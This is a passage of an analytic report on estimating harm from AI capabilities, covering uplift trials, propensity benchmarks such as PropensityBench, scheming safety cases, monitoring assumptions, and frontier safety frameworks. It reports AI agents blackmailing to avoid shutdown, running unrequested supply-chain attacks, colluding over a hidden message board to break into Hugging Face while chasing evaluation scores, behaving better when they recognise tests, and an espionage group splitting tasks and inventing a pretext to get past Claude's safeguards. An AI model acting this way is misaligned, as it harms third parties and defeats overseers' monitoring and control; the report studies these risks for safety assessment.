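The ratios of 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and measured different things. Together with the forecasts, they are good evidence that an assessor can't infer laboratory uplift from a benchmark score, but they don't show that the uplift is zero. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, studies of this kind understate the risk, because current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance is a reason to revise P(uplift) upwards, but novices would still have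 to follow it in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues' completion rates also can't be used as estimates of P(completion). The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But participants had only 156 hours in total and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, while an attacker might have years and accomplices.

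### Newer models and other kinds of attack

The trial provides little evidence about 2026 models. Even GPT-5 became available only on the trial's 28th day, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". There appear to be no reported results yet from laboratory trials with 2026 models.

Two studies of hacking show how quickly an uplift result can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for AISI with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically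 significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking. A person occasionally had to deal with a stalled process.

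In the first study, people had to understand the models' advice and act on it. When an agent does the whole task, the person's skill hardly matters, and a test of the AI alone measures most of the uplift. A capability test therefore comes much closer to measuring harm for attacks carried out entirely on computers than for attacks that need a laboratory. It still leaves out intent, access and safeguards. The targets also had no active defenders, who might use AI as well.

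Safeguards affected the two randomised studies differently. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests to get an answer. Their uplift estimate therefore includes some of the effect of safeguards, and multiplying it by a separate probability that safeguards fail would count that effect twice. Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off, so their estimate does need to be multiplied by that probability.

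The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, draws too strong a conclusion from a small trial. Reflection asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a virus and compared how much its Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped them. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But comparing two models can't show whether either helps more than having no model, and a trial of 20 people could easily miss a large difference. The high scorer may have known more biology, but that result still deserved investigation because the chance of misuse depends more on exceptional people than on the average person.

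### Who gets the help

Uplift also depends on what the attacker already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a harm as becoming feasible once an attacker has enough resources, such as expertise, money, materials and staff. AI can supply some of the missing ones. A novice may still have far too few even with the model's help, and a state may already have enough without it. The same model could make the difference for a trained biologist who lacks one skill.

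Most trials nevertheless study novices. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, excluded more skilled people, reasoning that they can already plan such attacks. That reasoning applies to whether a model creates new attackers, but not to how much more harm existing attackers could do. Chan and colleagues think that states may gain less in relative terms, but that even small improvements could matter more when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

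In their own trial, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with limited scientific training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unreleased model or internet search. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Only radiological plans showed material uplift, and after the developer added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

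The trial counted an improvement as material only if it was at least 10% of the scoring range and statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The improvement also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks. The trial is therefore better evidence that there was uplift in the radiological case than that there was none in the other three.

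### Completing the remaining steps

Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess how likely the plans were to succeed. Gupta and colleagues compared these guesses with a database of past plots by non-state groups and individuals who apparently intended to release an agent.

| Type of plot | Number | Agent actually used | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
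| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Records like these are some of the best evidence available for P(completion). None of the 89 biological plots caused 100 casualties, and the formula for a run of failures gives a 95% upper limit of 3.3% on the success rate. This limit assumes that the plots are independent and that future attackers resemble past ones. A model that helped attackers with the steps where they used to fail would raise the success rate.

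The experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 21% chance of causing mass casualties, although none of the 42 radiological plots on record had caused 100 casualties. Some of those plotters may not have been aiming for that many, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, ratings of written plans look like a poor substitute for P(completion).

### A million users

A small probability per person can become a large one when many people have access. Suppose a million people use a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the harm, as in the invented example. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one harm in a year is:

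1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With ten million users, the probability is above 99.99%. By this argument, showing that a widely available model has a dangerous capability nearly establishes that harm will occur, even though almost no users would cause any.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because all users face the same model and safeguards. In the example, safeguards fail for one malicious user in five. Suppose instead that in one year out of five someone publishes a way around them that works for everybody, and in other years nothing works. Success or failure at the remaining steps might be shared too. Perhaps the model's recipe has a one-in-ten chance of being sound enough for everyone who gets that far, and otherwise fails for all of them.

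| What the users share | Probability of at least one harm | Average number of harms when the shared conditions are met |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 1 |
| Whether safeguards fail | 20% | 5 |
| Whether safeguards fail and whether the recipe works | 2% | 50 |

In all three cases, each user's chance is one in a million, and harms average one per year over many years. Sharing makes a harmless year much more likely but a bad year much worse. A calculation that assumes independence can therefore greatly overstate the chance of any harm and understate how much harm could happen at once.

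The number of users can also mislead because nearly all of them have no wish to cause the harm, and adding more such people does not raise the risk. Ten determined people who each have a 10% chance of success produce a 65% chance of at least one harm, about the same as the million users. An estimate of misuse therefore needs to cover how many capable people want to cause the harm and whether wider access reaches more of them.

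Deployment experience can't easily settle the rate either. If a million people use a model for a year and no harm follows, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three harms per million users per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one harm among a million users in the next year would be 95%. For common harms such as fraudulent emails, the rate is probably high enough for the argument from wide access to succeed, but for mass-casualty attacks the argument depends on a rate that nobody has measured.

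### A documented case

Actual misuse provides evidence that capability tests cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the company, the group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm that was testing defences. The model carried out most of the campaign, although it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

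In this case, people with intent and access completed the espionage after safeguards failed, so P(H|C) for this kind of espionage is not negligible. The campaign took place around the time that novices in Aguirre and colleagues' trial were failing the harder attacks, which supports the view that trials of novices can miss what organised groups can do.

It is less clear how much uplift the group received, since state-sponsored hackers broke into organisations long before they had AI agents. We also can't estimate a rate from one case, because nobody knows how many other groups tried and failed, or succeeded without being caught. Anthropic could detect this campaign because the group used the model through Anthropic's own service, but a group running a downloaded model would leave no such record with the developer. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and security analysts build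 a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which would give assessors more evidence than single reports.

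## When the capability is present: estimating harm from the model's own actions

When people misuse a model, they supply the intent. But a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. P(H|C) then depends on the model's own propensity to act harmfully, which neither capability scores nor records of crime and terrorism measure.

### Where capability tests enter the estimate

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* uses three factors for the probability that a model causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals):

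P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme | it can) × P(unacceptable outcome | it schemes)

If C is the ability to scheme, the first factor is P(C), and the product of the other two is P(H|C). Tests of hacking or sabotage are evidence about the last factor, since a model that is bad at both will achieve little by scheming. They don't estimate the middle factor, the propensity to scheme.

For example, suppose a model is certainly capable of scheming. An assessor estimates a 1% chance that it will scheme and, based on tests, a 40% chance that it would cause the harm if it did. The probability of harm is then 0.4%. If the tests badly underestimated the model, the 40% could rise to at most 100%, which would raise the probability of harm to 1%. But if the true chance of scheming is 10%, the probability of harm is 4%, and further tests of the model's hacking ability would not reveal the mistake.

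The paper uses a low propensity only as supporting evidence, on the grounds that the science of alignment is too young to make it the core of a safety case. Developers could look for that evidence with *honeypots*, staged situations in which a model seems to have a real opportunity to pursue goals of its own. A model that never takes the opportunity provides some reassurance, as long as the situations are varied enough, the model isn't just pretending, and nobody modifies it afterwards. The three factors also cover only scheming, so they leave out the harm a model can do by openly breaking a rule to finish its work.

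### Why propensity is harder to measure

One success proves a capability, but propensity is a rate that varies with the situation. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 40% of the tasks that put it under strong pressure and in 0.1% of all others. If one task in 100 involves such pressure, the model breaks its rules in 0.5% of tasks overall. If one task in ten does, the same model breaks them in 4.1%. To estimate the rate in real use, an evaluator has to know which situations the model will meet and how often, and nobody knows this for rare, high-stakes situations.

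Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. In earlier simulations, models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. These cases show that some situations bring out the behaviour. But when researchers search for scenarios that produce misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour in the scenarios they find is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

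A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises four evaluations in five, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in AISI's tests, and behaves perfectly in those but misbehaves in 1% of real cases. Its measured rate would be 0.2%. To show that the real rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 1,500 clean runs instead of 299, and would have to know how often the model recognises a test. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough. Tests could also overstate the real rate, since a model that takes a scenario for a game might do things to a simulated company that it would not do to a real one.

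### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tries to measure propensity in models that may not have the dangerous capability. It gives AI agents simulated tools for harmful actions in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying or spreading itself). A model that cannot design a pathogen can still choose to use a tool described as designing one. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each combined with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

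In every task the agent has a job to finish and two tools that, according to its instructions, can both finish it. The rules forbid one of the tools and describe the damage it would do. The other is safe but never works. Whenever the agent calls it correctly, it returns an error that attributes the failure to the system behind the tool, not to the agent's request. Messages from increasingly senior people then press the agent to finish the job, through up to twelve levels of intensity. The pressure may come from, for example, a deadline, a shortage of money or a chance to gain more power. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has held out through every level.

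All four models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight chose the forbidden tool significantly more often under high pressure than under no pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest propensity, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0% under pressure.

That figure is alarming, but it is better suited to comparing models, or the same model under different conditions. It does not predict how Gemini would behave at work, where safe tools usually function. In this test, the agent could finish only by breaking the rules, and it had many chances to give in. An agent with a 12% chance of giving in at each of twelve levels would do so at least once in 78% of runs.

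In one such comparison, Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The tools' functions and the warnings about their consequences did not change. Much of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the tools' names rather than on the harm. An evaluator who had tested only the alarming names would have underestimated o4-mini's propensity almost fourfold.

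Sehwag and colleagues also report that a model's general capability is largely decoupled from its propensity. If so, an assessor can't infer the propensity factor from a benchmark score. A very capable model may be restrained, while a weak one may be reckless and could later gain the capability it lacks through better tools or further training. A developer who has relied on an inability argument and never measured propensity would then have no estimate of P(H|C) when it starts to matter.

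### A separate scale for propensities

The share of a model's choices that are bad depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Test designers solved a similar problem by estimating a person's ability and a question's difficulty on a common scale, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends their method to propensity. In the standard model, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so more ability always raises the probability of success.

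With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overcautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Each task therefore gets an "ideal band" of propensity, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

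θ is now the model's propensity. The first σ becomes small when the propensity is too low, and the second when it is too high. A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band, and a further adjustment for narrow bands keeps the probability near 0.5 at either limit. If there is no upper limit, the formula turns back into the one for ability.

The researchers had a language model rate the band for each task on a scale from −3 to +3, then calculated the θ that best explained a model's successes and failures. They pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and could measure how far each had moved. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and combining propensity with capability gave better predictions than either alone.

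One value of θ can predict different failure rates in different situations, because each situation has its own band. An assessor could therefore estimate the failure rate in deployment from a test that did not copy deployment exactly. But this works only if the model's θ is fairly stable. The jump in o4-mini's score after a change of names suggests that its θ may not be stable when dangerous tools are involved. The method also has not yet been shown to work on harmful behaviour.

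### How Anthropic multiplied the factors

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 applies this kind of reasoning to the company's own models, using words such as "low" instead of numbers. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic considers slightly more capable. The concern is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, corruption of a future model's training data, and a model copying itself out of the company's control.

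In the Risk Report, *misalignment* roughly means processing inside a model that could affect its output and that a reasonable person would find objectionable if they fully understood it. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that it has reason to believe exists from two unknown kinds. *Pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, while *context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that isn't prevented.

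| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm together) | – | Low |

Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so the probability of misbehaviour is high. It argues that the product is still low because the misbehaviour was not catastrophic and came from models trying to do well at their tasks. For pervasive misalignment, it argues that the probability itself is low, because training and testing would have revealed anything so widespread.

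In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi accepts that the multiplication is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. He also thinks context-dependent misalignment may be more dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it. This is a serious objection to treating narrow conditions as reassuring, since even a million ordinary conversations would provide almost no evidence about such a model.

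For context-dependent misalignment, the share of harm that nobody prevents is low only if Anthropic catches the model in time. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to do catastrophic harm, that some attempts would happen where monitoring covers them, that Anthropic would detect at least one, and that it would then act. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being detected, Anthropic would have an 88% chance of detecting at least one of twenty. But if the monitoring misses one attempt for a reason that applies to them all, twenty may be hardly easier to detect than one. The argument also fails when a single success would cause irreversible harm, so Anthropic argues separately about those cases.

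An earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) reached a more limited conclusion. Evidence about capability and propensity together gave strong reassurance against pathways that require long, highly reliable work without detection, but less reassurance against others. This fits the arithmetic, since each step that could fail or be detected lowers the probability that the whole plan succeeds.

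### If models can hide what they do

Most of these ratings depend on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Covert capabilities here are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain the models. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of concealing their reasoning and actions.

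Claim 1 allows Anthropic to treat a clean record as evidence of good propensities. An example with invented figures shows how much depends on that claim. An assessor starts with a 5% probability that a model is severely misaligned. Monitoring will expose a severely misaligned model 95% of the time if it lacks covert capabilities, but only 10% of the time if it has them. Models that are not severely misaligned never cause an alarm. Months of monitoring have produced no alarm.

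| Assessor's view of Claim 1 | Probability of severe misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|
| Certainly true | 0.26% |
| 90% likely to be true | 0.71% |
| Certainly false | 4.5% |

In the middle case, two thirds of the remaining probability comes from the one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 is false. More months of clean records would barely reduce that part.

Claim 1 is itself an inability argument, so it faces the usual difficulties of proving that a capability is absent. They are worse here because a model that can deceive evaluators could also fail their tests on purpose. Anthropic lists among its concerns that it may have misjudged covert capabilities. According to thezvi, it also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

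The developer would then need other evidence. They might try to show that the model could not do serious damage even if unmonitored, but this is becoming harder to show. Bowman (2025) discusses Anthropic's pilot report in *Lessons from the First Misalignment Safety Case* and notes that unmonitored models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes inferring a model's propensities from its internal activity instead of its behaviour, but describes this proposal as speculative.

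That leaves control, which means limiting what the model can reach and monitoring it in ways that work even if it tries to defeat them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* requires a red team that is better than the model at subverting these measures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the earlier model Mythos Preview, does not report a full test of this kind. In a correction three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

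The factors are also not independent if Claim 1 is false. Strong covert capabilities would make undetected misalignment more likely and its harm harder to prevent. If each factor were ten times higher than Anthropic thought, the product would be a hundred times higher. Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Thezvi rejects even that, arguing that a developer is unlikely to have guarded against misalignment it failed to notice.

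### Unrequested attacks

Some recent observations give more direct evidence of propensity than a capability score can. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported how often two OpenAI models carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of their task. Such an attack compromises software or a service that the real targets rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The whole environment was simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

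Two models could get the same score on a hacking test even if only one of them stayed within its task. AISI's result shows that Astra, which OpenAI had by then rated Critical for cyber risk, often went outside its task. But the rate counts only completed attacks, so it reflects both propensity and capability. If Sol completed only one in five of the attacks it started, it started them in about 32% of runs, and it may have been as likely as Astra to start an attack but less able to complete one. To separate propensity from capability, evaluators would have to count attempts as well as successes. The combined rate is more useful for estimating the probability of harm, as long as the simulated situation resembles a real one.

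During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

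A capability score could have shown that such agents were able to break into a company. The incident established that they would do so unasked, in at least one real situation, and that the measures meant to contain them failed. P(H|C) is therefore not negligible for this kind of break-in. But the agents shared a situation and were communicating with each other, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200, and their propensity should not be estimated as 700 in 1,200, or 58%.

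The motive matters too. If METR is right, the agents needed only a strong drive to do well on a test, not hostility towards Hugging Face or a long-term plan. That drive resembles the known misalignment whose expected harm Anthropic rates as low. Thezvi describes most of the damage in the OpenAI case as incidental and criticises Anthropic for concentrating on intentional harm. The objection has force, because an estimate that includes only deliberate sabotage would leave out incidental harm, however carefully it was calculated.

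A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic found them in a review of 141,006 runs, a rate of about one incident in 47,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about one in 18,000. Even at the observed rate, a developer would expect about 21 incidents in a million similar runs.

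The accuracy of the rate depends on how thorough the review was. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked which models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. Thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed the three incidents only when it looked back through its records after the events at OpenAI, and asks whether it would notice something worse. The incidents don't refute Claim 1, since the models left enough of a trace for a later review to find. But a trace is useful only if somebody reads it in time, and Anthropic didn't read this one in time.

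Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that on 14 August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic believed its arguments still supported "very low" for the eight pathways, but chose "low" because it had become less certain of those arguments. Because the two labels aren't tied to numbers, an outsider can't tell how much the incidents changed the estimate.

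## How safety frameworks turn test results into decisions

Developers have to decide whether to train, use and release a model while their estimates of P(H|C) are still this rough. The leading companies make these decisions under a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish such frameworks.

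Each framework sets *capability thresholds*, levels of capability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the comparable threshold, called High, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond the help they could get from the tools available in 2021.

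### A rule about who has to prove what

When a model is below a threshold, the developer relies on it lacking the dangerous capability and applies ordinary safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), these were the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and securing its weights against opportunistic thieves. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to add the stricter ASL-3 measures and argue in writing that they were sufficient. For example, it had to show by red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it would quickly find and fix any *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. So once a model crosses a threshold, the developer argues that P(H|C), rather than P(C), is low.

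OpenAI divides the work between a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The arguments OpenAI suggests for the Safeguards Report correspond to the factors in a misuse estimate. The company can argue that the model will not help malicious users, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access do not want to do harm. For harm caused by the model itself, it can argue that the model's values are good or that overseers would stop the model.

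None of this estimates the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model falls just short of a threshold, keeps its ordinary safeguards and has a 0.5% chance per year of leading to a catastrophe. Another model just crosses the threshold and would have a 1% chance per year with ordinary safeguards, but extra safeguards reduce that to 0.1%. The model that crossed the threshold is then one fifth as likely to lead to a catastrophe as the one that didn't.

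The threshold works more like a burden of proof in court, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive without establishing what happened. The threshold also doesn't specify how much proof is enough. OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed for "acceptable levels", but neither company gave a number. An April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two people who agree that the remaining risk is 0.1% a year could still disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

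The choice of thresholds also limits which harms the rule covers. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal pathway from the capability to the harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
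- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

The comparison with 2021 comes close to requiring that P(H|not C) be zero. Harms that fail any of the criteria must be handled another way. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Nine days later it began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Legal requirements may lead a company to list different risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons.

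### When testers cannot rule the capability out

Tests can also be inconclusive. The evaluators haven't shown that the model has the capability, but they can't make a convincing case that it doesn't. Developers describe this result as "cannot rule out".

To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the important harm pathways, and give strong evidence that the model lacked the skills they require. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources had failed to get useful results from a version of the model without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next full round of testing. If Anthropic could not do all this, it had to act as though the model had passed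 the relevant threshold. The company foresaw that there might be a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

When a developer acts as though a model has a capability as a precaution, the assessor's estimate should stay the same. An assessor who puts P(C) at 20% should keep using 20% in the equation, and should not report that the model has crossed the threshold.

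OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. If the automated tests stay below levels set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. It can also find that the model has crossed it, or ask for deeper research. The framework does not include "cannot rule out" as an option. But OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

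### The costs of the two mistakes

A developer in this position can make one of two mistakes. It can leave out safeguards that it needed, or pay for safeguards that it did not need. Adding them is worthwhile if the loss they would prevent, on average, is greater than their cost:

P(C) × L × r > K

Here L is the expected yearly loss if the model has the capability and the developer adds no safeguards, which is P(H|C) multiplied by the cost of the harm. The safeguards would prevent a share r of that loss and cost K per year. The developer should add them if P(C) is above the break-even value, K / (L × r).

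In the worked example where a model fails a test, P(H|C) is 2% per year. If the harm would cost $200 billion, about the smallest amount of economic damage that OpenAI counts as severe, L is $4 billion. If the safeguards prevent 80% of the loss and cost $320 million a year, the break-even probability is 10%.

| Evidence | P(C) | Loss prevented per year, on average | Worth $320 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
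| None yet | 30% | $960 million | Yes |
| Failure on a test with sensitivity 0.9 | 4.1% | $132 million | No |
| Failure on a test with sensitivity 0.5 | 17.6% | $565 million | Yes |
| Success | 100% | $3.2 billion | Yes |

A model that fails the weaker test probably lacks the capability, but the safeguards are still worth using. An assessor who cannot rule out the capability can therefore reasonably treat the model as having it, even without thinking that this is likely.

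But the comparison depends heavily on P(H|C). If P(H|C) were below 0.2%, these safeguards would cost more than the harm they prevented, even for a model that certainly had the capability. Someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is that unlikely can accept all the test results and still object to the safeguards.

The developer and its customers pay for safeguards, but most of the harm would fall on other people. In the example, a developer that expected to bear only 5% of the loss would save at most $160 million a year by adding the safeguards, so it would not add them even if it were sure of the capability. This is a good reason for developers to commit themselves before they see the results, and for someone else to check that they keep the commitment.

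The burden of safeguards is only partly known. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees to meet its ASL-3 security standard. Safeguards also hinder legitimate work, and in cybersecurity that can itself cause harm, because defenders use the same abilities as attackers.

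Costs rise steeply at higher thresholds, so an argument that easily justifies filtering a chatbot's answers may not justify stopping a company's research. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but it quotes a report by the think tank RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". At OpenAI's top threshold, called Critical, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If K in the example rose tenfold, the break-even probability would be 100%, and "cannot rule out" would no longer justify acting. But the harms at that level would probably be larger too, so this calculation doesn't settle whether to act.

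### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models. For users, the main addition was classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content, chiefly about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later explained that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. It said it had added the safeguards in such cases as a precaution.

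A developer that takes this precaution because it can't rule out one capability still has to rule out a more advanced one. ASL-3 security does not cover the most capable state attackers, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Anthropic therefore had to do a follow-up assessment to show that the model was far enough from the next threshold, which concerns substantial help for state weapons programmes.

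Anthropic also changed the ASL-3 standard in the month it came into use. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This is a sensible argument about how the harm would occur, but the timing illustrates a weakness of voluntary frameworks, since the company that has to meet the standard can also rewrite it.

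In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Biology was its main example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it could not use those results to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials had not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

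Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can choose to protect its own models, but it is much harder to ask competitors to accept large costs for the same reason. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and requirements that no company could meet alone.

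Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, thresholds mark the point at which a developer should make a "strong argument" about a specific risk, instead of triggering a fixed list of controls as they did before. For instance, the developer should argue that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models. Anthropic recommends this approach for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

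| Framework | To keep ordinary safeguards | If the evidence is inconclusive | If the stronger safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | Act as though the model has passed it | Restrict deployment and further training |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No fixed test; explain the judgement in a Risk Report | No automatic upgrade; assess and publish the risk | Explain the gap; a delay is mandatory only in some competitive situations |
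| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Stay below the preset test levels, with the advisory group's agreement | The advisory group decides and may ask for more research | No release at High; safeguards also required during development at Critical |

The competitive situations in Anthropic's policy concern models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

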